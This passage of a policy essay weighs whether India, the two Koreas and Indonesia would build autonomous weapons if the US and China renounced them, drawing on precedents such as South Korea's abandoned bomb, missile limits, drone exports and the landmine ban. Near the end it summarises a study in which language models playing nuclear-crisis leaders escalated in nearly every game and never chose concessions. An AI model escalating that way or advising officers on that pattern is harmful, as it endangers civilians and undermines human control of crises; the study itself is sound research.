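The United States and China are still discussing AI. In September 2026 the United States proposed a system for the two countries to warn each other about AI incidents that threaten national security, according to dpa-AFX's *AI On Track To 'crowd Out' Human Decision-making In Warfare*. The system would be a useful confidence-building measure, but it would not restrict any weapon.

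The Lima statement is a poor guide to what the superpowers might do about drones. Both leaders gave up very little by agreeing to it, since neither stands to gain from letting software start a nuclear war, but their armed forces want munitions that keep working under jamming. India and North Korea also have nuclear weapons, and neither was a party to the statement.

### Ray's predictions

Ray complained in 2018 that debates about autonomous weapons focus too much on the United States and China. She expected middle powers to want the weapons for their own reasons, such as South Korea's falling population, India's difficult borders and Indonesia's scattered islands.

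Her prediction for South Korea has held up best. She cited a projection that the country's population would fall by a quarter by 2060 and expected machines to help watch the border with the North. The army now hopes to replace most of its frontline guards with AI surveillance.

She expected surveillance to come before weapons on India's border, and the army's "silent sentry" robots fit that prediction. Some of her other ideas have not appeared in any announced programme. She imagined swarms that would protect soldiers and civilians during fighting in Kashmir's towns, though she thought full autonomy in a city was not yet realistic. She also suggested that a network of sensors and armed machines might destroy Pakistan's short-range nuclear weapons before anyone could fire them. The 1,000 km munition that the Indian army wants might be able to hunt for mobile launchers, but no published requirement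 includes that role.

For Indonesia, she described machines that would find intruding Chinese fishing boats, warn them and perhaps fire warning shots. Indonesia did turn to drones and uncrewed vessels for patrols, but its most ambitious project, the KSOT submarine, fires torpedoes, which are unsuitable for warning fishing boats.

Ray hardly discussed jamming, exports or cheap attack drones, which have since shaped Indian and Korean plans at least as much as border patrols have. She did see the appeal of self-reliance and urged India to produce autonomous systems instead of buying them. Much of what she got right concerns cameras and sensors, which she discussed together with lethal weapons. Her paper is good evidence that middle powers have local motives, but she assumed that the most powerful states would keep building, so it cannot show what middle powers would do if the superpowers stopped.

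### Which motives would survive

Suppose the United States and China stopped developing, deploying and exporting mobile weapons that search for their own targets, and other governments could check this reasonably well. The two countries would keep their piloted drones, missiles and ships. Russia, Israel, Turkey and Ukraine would carry on as they do now.

The table gives a judgement on what would happen to six motives in each state if the United States and China held back. The entries on prestige are the least certain, because officials seldom admit that it motivates them.

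| Motive | India | South Korea | North Korea | Indonesia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regional rival | Survives (Pakistan) | Survives (North Korea) | Survives (South Korea) | Hardly present |
| Threat from a superpower | Weakens (China) | Minor | Mostly survives (United States) | Mostly survives (Chinese ships) |
| Too few soldiers | Minor | Survives | No sign of it | Survives, as too few patrol ships |
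| Self-reliance | Survives | Survives, may grow | Survives | Survives |
| Exports | Survives, may grow | Survives, may grow | Uncertain | Minor |
| Prestige | Weakens | Weakens | Mostly survives | Weakens |

If the United States and China held back, other countries would probably have more reason to build autonomous weapons for export but less reason to build them for prestige. Indian and South Korean companies would have fewer competitors if American and Chinese ones left the market. Prestige partly depends on what the strongest states own, so a weapon that both superpowers had given up might bring less of it. That would matter less to Kim Jong Un, who could boast of having something the Americans lacked.

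If the United States and China held back from autonomous weapons, the threat they pose to other countries would change less than it might seem. Kim would still face the American bombers and missiles he fears, and Indonesia would still face Chinese ships around the Natuna Islands.

Most of these motives could also lead a state to build remotely controlled drones, since a shipyard can win orders with a remotely controlled boat. Jamming and a shortage of soldiers are better reasons to want autonomy itself, and neither depends on whether the United States or China owns autonomous weapons.

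### How restraint might spread

China's influence on India would be the strongest. A swarm attack from Tibet would leave Indian gun crews very little time to approve each shot. If China gave up such swarms and stopped helping Pakistan build them, India would have less need for guns that fire automatically. But a large enough raid by ordinary drones, like Pakistan's in May 2025, creates nearly the same need.

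India would also have to believe the promise. A Chinese pledge based on the five characteristics would not reassure India, because it would permit almost all autonomous weapons. A broader pledge with some way to check compliance would help, but India would still have to trust Pakistan. In the threshold calculation, concern about Pakistan was enough to keep India building unless China's decision also changed Pakistan's.

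The superpowers could also deny other states technology, but they would have to restrict exports as well as give up the weapons themselves. Otherwise Chinese companies could keep exporting magnets, camera sensors and battery cells, which have civilian uses, after China's army had given up autonomous munitions. China already requires official approval for exports of military and dual-use goods, according to the Lieber Institute, and the United States reviews foreign sales of autonomous weapons. Both could therefore tighten controls quickly, which would limit how many drones other states could make but not their access to software.

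American pressure would matter most in South Korea, which depends on the United States for its defence and joined the American 2023 declaration on the responsible military use of AI. The two armies expect to fight together, so American commanders would have good reason to object to South Korean munitions that might mistake an American vehicle for a North Korean one. The United States has much less influence over India, which is not a treaty ally and buys fighters from France. Indonesia gets its armed drones from Turkey, and North Korea has Russian help, so neither would lose its main partner if the United States and China held back.

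The United States is currently pushing against restraint. Grantland and colleagues report that the Trump administration wants allies to use American AI and regards many international efforts to regulate AI as burdensome. Both the United States and China declined to endorse a non-binding text on military AI that 35 countries accepted in February 2026.

The war in Ukraine has been a more persuasive example for planners in Seoul and Jakarta than the American one, although officials in other countries do borrow American terms such as "in the loop". If both superpowers renounced autonomous weapons while Russia and Ukraine kept improving theirs, the example from an actual war would probably impress officers more.

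American and Chinese restraint might have the most influence in Indonesia, where no military unit or company depends on autonomous weapons yet. If the finance ministry wanted to refuse to fund them, it could point out that even the United States and China do without them.

### How restraint might backfire

An ally that feels less protected may build more autonomous weapons of its own. South Korea counts on American forces to help stop a North Korean attack. If the United States gave up munitions that can find North Korean launchers despite jamming, Seoul might supply them itself. In Horowitz's theory, a state can rely on an ally's protection instead of adopting a weapon. South Korea would be doing the reverse, adopting the weapon to replace the part of that protection it had lost.

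How strongly Seoul reacted would depend on what the United States used instead of autonomous weapons. More missiles, aircraft or troops could leave South Korea as safe as before. Seoul would be more alarmed if American restraint looked like the first step of a withdrawal. Nobody has observed either reaction, because South Korea's drone programme has grown alongside the American one. The history of nuclear weapons offers better evidence of how allies respond.

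Pakistan could react in the same way if China stopped supplying it, by building cruder weapons of its own. India would then see a more active Pakistani programme even as China held back.

If the United States and China had no autonomous weapons, such weapons would also be more valuable to weaker states, because the "levelling effect" that Wyatt predicted would be larger. North Korea would gain the most. In the scoring used for the two games, the value of building alone would rise, perhaps by enough to turn an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma. The advantage might not last long, because the United States and China could add autonomous modes to their piloted drones within months if they felt threatened.

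### The case for "regardless"

In the mid-2000s, well before people talked of an American–Chinese race in military AI, South Korea built a sentry gun that, by some accounts, had an automatic mode. India ordered its Harops in 2009. Both countries had, and still have, an enemy across the border and a task for the weapon. Since then the parts have become much cheaper and the software is free, so building such a weapon now takes less motivation.

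A country can also build autonomous weapons without deliberately choosing to. If jamming makes an army's munitions miss, its engineers can add an autonomous mode in an update without a minister having to consider whether China has given up autonomous weapons. I think this is the most persuasive part of the argument, and it applies to India and both Koreas. It is weaker for Indonesia, whose navy mostly needs to find boats and talk to their crews.

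North Korea is the easiest to predict, because Kim wants AI in his weapons and the United States has little left to threaten him with. China could put pressure on the country by cutting off electronics, but Russia might supply some of them instead.

### The case against

Much of this evidence is about drones. Apart from ships' close-in guns and the Israeli munitions that India and South Korea bought, nobody has shown that any of the four countries has a working weapon that selects its own targets. They have built aircraft, boats and missiles that could carry one, but may still be undecided about adding it. South Korea has kept a soldier in control of the SGR-A1 gun, and buyers of another Korean gun asked for safeguards though no superpower had told them to. If these buyers wanted human control when the superpowers were setting no example, more buyers might want it if the superpowers set one.

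Restraint by the United States and China could also change how many autonomous weapons these states build, and for which targets, even if it didn't stop them from building any. India would probably keep munitions that attack radars whatever China did. Weapons that search for people are harder to justify and less useful against a modern army, and a state might give them up if China and the United States had. That would protect civilians much more than building a few hundred fewer anti-radar munitions would.

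The thought experiment is also unrealistic because it changes only one thing at a time. Two governments that had given up a useful weapon would not want weaker states to keep it. They would have good reason to restrict parts, refuse arms sales and pressure Pakistan together, whereas today each gains by arming its friends against the other. A South Korean government that still wanted autonomous weapons would then be defying both the United States, its only treaty ally, and China, one of its biggest trading partners.

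## What happened with earlier weapons when the great powers held back?

The great powers have seldom given up a useful weapon and left other states free to decide for themselves. More often they kept it and tried to deny it to everybody else, as with nuclear weapons, or did not join a ban that smaller states had written, as with landmines. Two cases are closer to the question about autonomous weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union scrapped a class of missiles, and India and the two Koreas went on to build missiles of that class. The United States and China gave up lasers that blind people, and hardly any other country has built them, probably because few armies wanted them much.

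### How South Korea gave up its bomb

In early 1970 the Nixon administration decided to withdraw 20,000 of the 63,000 American troops in South Korea. Park Chung-hee, the country's military ruler, objected strongly and began to doubt that the United States would defend him. A historian cited in *The United States and South Korea's Nuclear Weapons Program, 1974-1976, Part I* (Burr, 2017) calls the withdrawal a major catalyst for Park's secret nuclear weapons programme, Project 890. *Park Chung Hee, the US-ROK Strategic Relationship, and the Bomb* (Hayes, Moon and Bruce, 2011) reports that by 1975 the project had teams for missiles, nuclear warheads and chemical warheads. According to a declassified CIA report it draws on, the fifty or so people designing the nuclear warhead squabbled and made little progress.

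Park also needed plutonium, and his government was negotiating to buy a French reprocessing plant that would extract it from used reactor fuel. In October 1975 the South Korean ambassador in Washington argued that the plant was too small for weapons. An American official replied that it could produce 20 kg of plutonium in a year of continuous running, enough for about three bombs like the one dropped on Nagasaki. The ambassador conceded that this was "devastating".

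The United States could threaten to withhold things South Korea badly wanted. *Memorandum From Jan Lodal and David Elliott* (1975) told Secretary of State Henry Kissinger that Seoul could lose a pending loan for its second American-built power reactor over the plant it wanted to buy from France. Canada, which was also selling South Korea a reactor, pressed it to ratify the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), whose members without nuclear weapons promise not to make them. Seoul ratified it in April 1975. Even France did not object to losing the sale, provided somebody repaid the roughly $4 million its company had spent. Park ended the French negotiations in January 1976 and suspended the whole project that December, after American officials had told his ministers that it threatened the alliance.

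Hayes and colleagues think reassurance mattered more than the threats. In 1975 the US defense secretary said publicly that the United States was ready to use nuclear weapons against North Korea. After North Korean soldiers killed two Americans at the border in August 1976, the United States sent warships and flew daily practice bombing runs. The scientists' poor results also made the project easier to give up.

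Lodal and Elliott had doubted that South Korean restraint would last, because the reasons for wanting a bomb remained. In January 1977 President Jimmy Carter ordered a plan to remove American nuclear weapons from South Korea, and that September Park's government restarted the missile work. But in June 1978 the CIA found no evidence that anyone there was designing a nuclear weapon.

South Korea started a nuclear programme when American protection seemed to weaken, and stopped when the protection looked firmer and the programme had become expensive to continue. This supports the worry that Seoul would build more autonomous weapons if it saw American restraint as the start of a withdrawal. However, the United States kept its own nuclear weapons throughout and relied on them to protect South Korea, which had none.

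### Why pressure failed with India and North Korea

India exploded its first nuclear device in May 1974, using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied. According to the Canadian Coalition for Nuclear Responsibility, a campaign group, Canada's prime minister had warned that such a test would make his country reassess its nuclear cooperation, and Indira Gandhi, India's prime minister, dismissed the concern as "hypothetical". Canada ended the cooperation after the test, but India already had the reactor, the engineers and the plutonium.

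India had no protector whose departure it feared. It lost a border war with China in 1962, and China tested a nuclear bomb two years later. India also rejected the NPT as unfair, because the treaty lets five states keep their bombs. When India tested again in 1998, the United States imposed sanctions, but it lifted most of them within a few years and agreed in 2008 to trade with India in civilian nuclear technology.

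North Korea made plutonium in its own reactor, so no foreign supplier could stop it by cancelling a contract, and it traded too little with the United States for sanctions to threaten much. It did respond for a while when the United States held back. In 1991 the Americans removed their last nuclear weapons from South Korea, and the two Koreas then agreed that neither would have any. International inspectors visited the North's reactor in 1992 and found that its account of its plutonium did not match what they found. A 1994 deal with the United States froze the reactor until 2002. The North left the NPT in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

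American restraint on the peninsula may have gained some time, but it did little to reduce the threat to North Korea, because American missiles and bombers elsewhere could still reach Pyongyang. In 1975 Lodal and Elliott warned that if South Korea began building a reprocessing plant, the North would press its allies for the same capability. The South gave up the plant, but that did not stop the North from building a bomb either.

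Indonesia's president, Sukarno, boasted in 1965 that the country would soon have an atomic bomb, though it was nowhere near making one. He was seeking prestige, and Indonesia was in a quarrel with Malaysia and Britain. His successors dropped the idea after he fell from power, and Indonesia ratified the NPT in 1979.

### Limits on South Korea's missiles

Pressure on South Korea worked less well with missiles. In 1979, in return for American missile technology, it agreed to build no missiles with a range above 180 km or a payload above 500 kg (Defense News, 2021). According to *U.S. Lifts Missile Limits on South Korea* (Kim, 2021), the United States wanted to block a South Korean nuclear force, for which short-range missiles with light warheads would be of little use. The two governments then gradually loosened the limits. Carnegie Endowment's *Solid Ambitions* (2020) gives the history up to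 2020.

| Year | Change | Background |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | Range limit rises to 300 km | South Korea joins the Missile Technology Control Regime |
| 2012 | Range limit rises to 800 km | North Korea sinks a South Korean warship and shells an island in 2010 |
| 2017 | Payload limit ends | North Korea improves its missiles rapidly and tests its sixth nuclear device |
| 2020 | Solid-fuel space rockets become legal | South Korea wants its own spy satellites |
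| 2021 | All limits end | South Korea's president visits Washington |

In 1979 South Korea aimed for longer-range missiles than North Korea did, and the North had not yet flown its first Scud. Limiting the South's missiles did not stop the North from overtaking it, and the North's progress then gave Seoul its best arguments for ending the limits. American leverage still delayed South Korea's longer-range missiles for decades. An agreement on autonomous munitions might cause a similar delay, although Seoul needs American technology less than it did in 1979.

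South Korea has kept its promise not to build nuclear weapons partly by building more large missiles. It is now deploying the Hyunmoo-5, a 36-tonne missile that can carry a warhead of about 8 tonnes, according to Mandal's *South Korea deploys Hyunmoo-5 ballistic missile*. It can fly between 300 and 3,000 km, depending on the warhead's weight. Yeni Şafak's *South Korea begins deploying heavy-duty 'monster' missile to frontline units* reports that in October 2025 Ahn Gyu-back, then defence minister, argued for a large number of these missiles because the NPT rules out nuclear weapons.

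The two superpowers also limited their own missiles. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 barred the United States and the Soviet Union from having any ground-launched missile with a range between 500 and 5,500 km. It lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew and accused Russia of cheating. In those years North Korea tested the Nodong, which has a range of over 1,000 km, and India tested several versions of its Agni missile. South Korea extended the range of its missiles to 800 km, while Indonesia built no comparable missile.

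This is the closest precedent for what might happen if the United States and China gave up autonomous weapons, and it suggests that others would build them anyway. The superpowers kept missiles on ships and aircraft, just as they would keep piloted drones, so their restraint removed few of the threats other states faced. But the comparison has a large gap, because China never joined the INF Treaty and built hundreds of the missiles it banned. India might have built fewer if China had also held back.

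### Armed drones that America would not sell

The United States used armed drones for thousands of strikes but sold them to hardly anyone. The Missile Technology Control Regime, a voluntary arrangement several governments set up in 1987, discourages exports of anything that can carry more than 500 kg further than 300 km. Its founders designed it for missiles but included drones because most drones then were practice targets or short-range scouts that behaved much like missiles. The rules stayed in place when drones became reusable aircraft.

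Before 2011, only the United States, Britain and Israel had armed drones, according to *China Has Made Drone Warfare Global* (Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann, 2020). Another 18 countries obtained them between 2011 and 2019. The full article, republished by Al Majalla, lists 11 that bought from China and only one, France, that bought from the United States. Nine of China's 11 customers were not democracies when they first acquired the drones. Over the whole period, non-democracies were more than eight times as likely as democracies to acquire armed drones. They were over four times as likely to pursue them, according to ThePrint's *China has become a major exporter of armed drones*, which describes the underlying study.

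That study, *Who's prone to drone?* (Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann, 2022), follows countries from 1994 to 2019. It found that regime type made no significant difference before 2011, when China was not yet selling. The change in 2011 is good evidence that Chinese supply mattered, although wars in Libya, Syria and Yemen also began around then. The study also found that security threats were not the only cause, since states seeking status were more likely to pursue armed drones.

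Turkey soon overtook China as the leading seller of armed drones. The *Drone Proliferation Dataset* (2024) from CNAS, a Washington think tank, lists 69 sales of armed drones by China, Turkey and the United States to 40 countries between 2018 and September 2023. Turkey made 65% of the sales, China 26% and the United States 8%. CNAS argues that the United States gave competitors an opening by adhering to the export rules.

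The rules were probably only part of the reason. In July 2020 the Trump administration reinterpreted them so that drones slower than 800 km/h were easier to sell, but CNAS found that the United States still rarely exported armed ones. Army Recognition, a trade publication, reports that Chinese drones were much cheaper and arrived sooner. Some of these customers would have bought from China even if the United States had been willing to sell.

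Indonesia bought Chinese CH-4 drones before it turned to Turkey. South Korea developed an armed drone, and North Korea built a lookalike of the American Reaper. India had more trouble. It would not buy from China, which was arming Pakistan, and in 2020 a retired Indian general complained that the country still had no armed drone. He evidently meant reusable ones, since India had owned single-use Harops for years. India ordered 31 armed American drones in 2024.

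American export limits therefore probably delayed India, which could not use the main alternative supplier, but had little effect on Indonesia. They are weaker evidence about the effect of American restraint in general, because the United States limited only its sales. It kept using the drones itself, and any government could see from that how useful they were.

### Bans on landmines and cluster munitions

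Landmines are a test of the opposite possibility, that smaller states might give up a weapon while the largest powers keep it. In the mid-1990s the CCW talks produced only modest limits on mines because every state had to agree. Lloyd Axworthy, Canada's foreign minister, held a conference in Ottawa in October 1996 and ended it by inviting governments to return in fourteen months to sign a complete ban. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) reports that 122 did. Some campaigners now want to follow the same route with autonomous weapons.

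The Mine Ban Treaty forbids its members to use, make, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines. The United States, Russia and China never joined, but 94 countries have destroyed more than 55 million mines. For years even the large countries outside the treaty mostly avoided using mines. Global Rift attributes this to the stigma the treaty created.

Of the four states, only Indonesia has joined the landmine ban treaty, which it ratified in 2007. India and South Korea appear to be producing or developing mines, and North Korea has recently used them, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026). South Korea never really had to make its choice under American restraint. Common Dreams' *Global Landmine Ban Treaty Faces Greatest Threat in Decades as Casualties Surge* (2026) notes that Presidents Barack Obama and Joe Biden both exempted the Korean peninsula from their limits on American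 landmines, and that the Trump administration reversed those limits in 2025.

The treaty has lost members for the first time. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave notice on 27 June 2025, Finland on 10 July and Poland on 20 August, according to Human Rights Watch (2025). Each withdrawal took effect six months later, and all five governments cited the threat from Russia. Lebanon has since joined, bringing the total to 162 members. The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026) reports that Poland wants almost 15 million mines and that Finland plans to start making a million in 2028.

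Ukraine is still a member of the Ottawa mine ban treaty because a state cannot complete its withdrawal during a war. Ukraine says it has suspended the treaty, which the treaty does not allow. It makes mines with 3D printers and drops them from drones.

Finland gave up mines without waiting for the United States to do so, and later took them back. *Från umbärlig till nödvändig?*, a study by Sweden's defence research agency, FOI, found that the main cause of the reversal was a new view of Russian tactics after the war in Ukraine. Political changes in the United States and Finland, demography and money also played a part. India and South Korea, which have dangerous neighbours too, never gave up their mines.

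Cluster munitions have a similar history. These weapons scatter small bombs over a wide area, and the ones that fail to explode can kill civilians years later. Norway led talks outside the CCW, and governments signed a ban in 2008. More than 110 states have joined, but the United States, Russia and China have not. Indonesia signed in 2008 but had not ratified by 2025, and India and the two Koreas have done neither. In March 2025 Lithuania became the first country to leave.

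The cluster munitions treaty exempts a munition that carries fewer than ten small bombs if each bomb weighs more than 4 kg, can detect and attack a single target, and can destroy and deactivate itself. The negotiators accepted that sensors able to find a vehicle were a way to spare civilians. A government that wanted to keep autonomous munitions could make the same argument about their sensors.

### Lasers that blind

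In 1995 a Chinese state company was advertising a laser that could damage eyesight at long range, and the US Army was preparing to buy one of its own. The ICRC and Human Rights Watch campaigned against such weapons. That October, CCW members adopted a protocol that bans lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently, as well as their transfer. The US Army cancelled its programme. China joined the protocol in 1998 and the United States in 2009.

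India accepted the ban in 1999. South Korea belongs to the CCW but seems not to have accepted the protocol that contains the ban, and Indonesia and North Korea have not joined the CCW. North Korea reportedly aimed lasers at two American helicopters near the DMZ in 2003. Apart from that report, none of the four is known to have fielded such a weapon.

The ban on blinding lasers shows that a ban can work without inspectors and before a weapon spreads, even under the CCW's consensus rule. But armies gave up little, because they kept lasers that measure distance, guide bombs or dazzle people temporarily, and they already had rifles for stopping an enemy soldier. It is hard to know how many would have bought blinding lasers without the ban.

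### Where autonomous weapons fit

The table compares the weapons on four features that might explain these outcomes. The entries are rough judgements.

| Weapon | Cost | Can outsiders detect it? | Military value | Could a supplier cut it off? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Very high | Usually, from plants and tests | Very high | Early on |
| Ballistic missiles | High | Yes, from test flights | High | Early on |
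| Armed drones | Moderate | Yes | High | Only while there were few sellers |
| Landmines | Very low | Poorly, until somebody uses them | High for a state facing invasion | No |
| Cluster munitions | Moderate | Poorly, until somebody uses them | Moderate to high | Partly |
| Blinding lasers | Moderate | Poorly | Low | Hardly |
| Autonomous weapons | From about $450 | The drone, but not how it chooses targets | High under jamming, if it works | For millions, but not for thousands |

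Cheap autonomous weapons are closer in price to mines than to missiles. The United States could put pressure on South Korea's nuclear weapons program by holding up a loan for a reactor, but a government doesn't need that kind of loan to get a $450 drone. More ambitious systems, such as India's 1,000 km munition, will cost far more and leave more time for outside pressure.

A weapon's ability to choose its own targets is harder to detect than anything else in the table. A nuclear reprocessing plant needs a large building, and a missile must be flight-tested before anyone can rely on it. But mines in a warehouse are also hard to find, and most countries have banned them anyway. States without a serious enemy don't seem to need much proof that others have given up a weapon before they do the same. India would want more proof from Pakistan.

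Autonomous weapons are much closer in military value to armed drones than to blinding lasers. In every case here where a weapon was valuable and a state had an enemy nearby, the state either built it or, like South Korea with nuclear weapons, relied on a protector that already had it. Indonesia has no comparable enemy, and it signed both the mine and cluster munition treaties. Of the four countries, it would be the most likely to join a new treaty.

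A supplier could interfere most with mass production, as Ukraine's trouble getting Chinese parts showed. But a cutoff might lead a country to make the parts itself. Turkey's armed drones relied on Western parts, which ProPublica traced from photographs and UN reports. When Canada stopped supplying the drones' cameras in 2020, Turkey switched to its own.

Armed drones are the best precedent for autonomous weapons. Export limits delayed some buyers, while others found new sellers within a few years. Autonomous weapons will probably be even harder to restrict, because an army can add the software to drones it already has.

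### Is software too different?

One objection is that these cases don't apply because autonomy is software. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, repeat three differences between AI and nuclear weapons that Henry Kissinger and the political scientist Graham Allison pointed out. Private companies lead AI development, small laboratories can make advances without large factories, and the technology may change before diplomats finish negotiating.

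Fujimoto and Benz add that inspectors have nothing to measure that would show what a neural network will do. Under the INF Treaty, inspectors had to distinguish two Soviet missiles that looked identical from the outside, only one of which was illegal, and they did so by measuring the neutrons from the warheads.

The landmine treaty suggests a partial reply. A Claymore is a small mine that fires steel balls in one direction. Under the treaty, a soldier may set it off by hand but may not rig it with a tripwire for a victim to trigger. The weapon is the same in both cases, and the law depends on who or what sets it off. A rule on autonomous weapons could work the same way, by requiring a person to approve each strike on people. It would not need to describe the software, so it would not go out of date with each new model. Private companies may write the software, but armies still buy and launch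 the weapons.

The two cases differ in speed and scale. Soldiers have to fit tripwires one at a time, and the next patrol may find them. A software update could change ten thousand drones overnight without leaving a visible trace. India and Pakistan could both accept a rule requiring human approval and still suspect each other of having the update ready.

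## Would these states be worse off if all of them built autonomous weapons?

The arms-race argument rests on the assumption that, whatever the autonomous weapon, every state is worse off when all of them build it than when all hold back. Munitions that can hunt for nuclear missile launchers would probably make these states less safe, even if everyone had them. But guns that shoot down drones by themselves might make them safer. If so, a state that chooses not to build those guns gives up a useful defence and gets nothing in return.

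No two countries have yet fought each other with large numbers of weapons that choose their own targets, so most of the evidence comes from theory and a few war games.

### Faster than a commander can follow

Michael Horowitz, the political scientist behind adoption-capacity theory, set out the danger in his 2019 article "When Speed Kills". He drew on older deterrence research and military history, not experiments. According to *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills*, a talk summary from the AI governance research centre GovAI, he focused on the potential of autonomous weapons to act faster than people and to reduce people's control over what happens in battle.

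Suppose two neighbours both let their weapons respond automatically. A drone strays over the border, and a gun switches on its radar to aim and shoots the drone down within seconds. A munition circling on the other side detects the radar signal, dives at it and kills the gun's crew. Officers in both capitals then hear that the other country has attacked, though nobody ordered an attack.

Fear of a quick defeat could do harm even without an accident. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, explains that a government that expects to lose a conventional war quickly may prepare to launch nuclear weapons as soon as its sensors report an attack, or may let local commanders launch them without asking. Either step makes a false alarm more dangerous. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the officer on watch, Stanislav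 Petrov, correctly told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned. An officer who has learned to trust the software, or who has only thirty seconds to decide, may not question the warning.

Horowitz gives nearly as much space to reasons not to worry. Armed forces want weapons that work, and leaders dislike giving up control over the decision to escalate. Software that detects a missile launch sooner gives a leader more time to think. Nuclear-armed states already plan for conventional wars that quickly go badly. He concludes that nobody has the evidence to make even a weak empirical claim about which effects will be stronger.

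### Hunting for nuclear launchers

In Horowitz's view, the most important factor is whether a state trusts its "second strike", its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. A state can wait during a crisis if it trusts that ability. If it has doubts, it has a reason to fire first and to automate its nuclear forces in risky ways.

Many states protect their ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack by moving missiles around on trucks. Drones that watch roads for days, and software that combines their pictures with other intelligence, might find those trucks. Ordinary explosives would be enough to destroy them, so a state could lose nuclear weapons while a war was still conventional.

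Horowitz doubts that this would work well. The attacker would have to find nearly all the launchers at once, pass on their positions and strike before they moved, against an enemy trying to hide them. At 400 km/h, the munition with a 1,000 km range that India's army wants would need 45 minutes to reach a launcher 300 km away. By then, a truck-mounted launcher moving at 30 km/h could be anywhere within about 22 km of where the army last saw it, an area of nearly 1,600 square kilometres. A munition that searched this area might find the launcher, and fifty would be more likely to.

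The owner of the launchers need only believe that the enemy might try such an attack, not that it would succeed. A RAND study for the US Air Force found that a single new technology is rarely the main cause when deterrence fails, and that the risk is greatest when several technologies work together. Hunting launchers would combine at least four: drones, satellites, recognition software and fast missiles.

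### Two games that went badly

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, a 2020 RAND report, describes a war game in which players commanded AI and autonomous systems in a conventional conflict. The speed of those systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. To show resolve, the players also changed how much autonomy their weapons had.

That second finding is troubling for real crises. An enemy can't see a software setting, so a government that wanted to send this signal would have to announce it and hope to be believed. If the enemy did believe it, the threat would work because people had given up some of their power to stop. RAND also expected machines to be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals that the other side wants to de-escalate.

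RAND called its report exploratory. One game can show that something is possible, but not how often it would happen. The report is also six years old, and the software has changed a great deal since.

In a newer set of games, reported in Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), large language models rather than people played the leaders of two fictional nuclear-armed states. The three models were GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both players simultaneously announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announced intention.

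Both sides signalled that they might use nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games (95%). The same share of games included the simulated use of tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, and 76% reached threats of strategic nuclear attack. When one side took a nuclear step, the other backed down only a quarter of the time. The models never chose any of the eight available concessions. Full-scale nuclear war occurred three times, twice because a rule that simulates accidents raised a model's choice to the maximum.

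These numbers depend heavily on how Payne set up the games. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. The deadlines came with particular scenarios, so their effect is hard to separate from that of other details, such as the warning in some scenarios that the opportunity might not come again. Payne did not have people play the same games for comparison. Developers have since replaced all three models with stronger ones.

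The study also has little bearing on munitions, because recognising a tank does not involve reasoning about reputation. It is more relevant to decision-support systems, since a headquarters that asks a language model for options in a crisis might receive a list that includes no concessions. Payne points out that nobody proposes letting such models make nuclear decisions, but an officer under time pressure could still rely on their advice.

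### Losing a machine instead of a crew

In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone, and Russia publicly ignored it. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels in Syria. *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022) tests whether the drone's lack of a crew explains the difference in Russia's response.

He recruited 28 Americans with military experience, divided them into seven teams and gave each team half an hour to respond to a crisis in which a fictional country had shot down an unarmed US reconnaissance aircraft over an ally's territory. He told four teams that the aircraft was a drone and the other three that it was a plane whose crew of four had died. He assigned participants to the two versions at random, and the scenario was otherwise identical.

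None of the four teams that lost a drone recommended military strikes, while all three that lost a crew did. If the type of aircraft made no difference, a split this clean would occur about once in 35 tries. One officer on a team that lost a Predator drone summed up its mood as "We are not going to war over a Predator". Lin-Greenberg then surveyed 158 US military officers and again found milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the crew survived.

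This is the best experimental evidence that uncrewed weapons can calm a crisis, but it has several limits. All the participants were American, and the United States can replace a drone more easily than Indonesia can. The teams responded to a script instead of a live opponent. The drones were remotely piloted and unarmed, and the experiment tested how their owner would react to losing one. A loitering munition destroys itself anyway, so the reaction that matters is that of the people it hits, who may be just as angry as if a pilot had dropped a bomb.

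Restraint after a loss can also encourage attacks. In another of Lin-Greenberg's war games, players were readier to shoot at drones because they expected little retaliation. RAND's players similarly found that crewed forces may deter an attack better than uncrewed ones. Leaders also use force more often when no crew is at risk, an effect Lin-Greenberg calls moral hazard. Dizikes (2025), in *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*, quotes him as saying that what happens when drones become more autonomous is still an open question.

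For Indonesia, the calming effect may be the larger one. If a Chinese ship sank an uncrewed patrol boat near the Natuna Islands, Jakarta could let the matter pass more easily than if sailors had died. But a KSOT submarine that torpedoed a Chinese ship by mistake would raise tensions.

### Would civilians be safer?

Horowitz notes that tired, angry or badly trained soldiers make mistakes that kill people. Software might make fewer, but whether it does depends on what the autonomous weapon replaces. A munition that dives at one truck will probably harm fewer bystanders than a barrage of unguided shells along the same road. But a munition can be just as accurate when a person approves each strike, so most of the benefit comes from the guidance, not the autonomy.

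Autonomous weapons are especially dangerous to civilians where civilian traffic is heavy. If an area had 20 army trucks and 2,000 civilian lorries, software that recognised 95% of the army trucks but mistook 1% of the lorries for them would pick out 19 army trucks and 20 lorries, so more than half of its attacks would hit civilians. These numbers are invented, but the problem arises whenever civilian vehicles far outnumber military ones. An operator who looked at the 39 pictures could reject most of the mistakes. On an empty stretch of front, or far out at sea, the same software would do little harm to civilians.

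A software error can also do more harm than one gunner's misjudgment, because an error in a target profile will affect every munition that carries it. And if moral hazard leads governments to strike more often, civilians could be worse off in total even though each strike harms fewer of them.

### Attackers and defenders

Jervis argued that the security dilemma eases when defending is easier than attacking, because a state can then protect itself without frightening its neighbours. On this view, whether autonomous weapons help attackers or defenders matters more than how many of them two rivals own.

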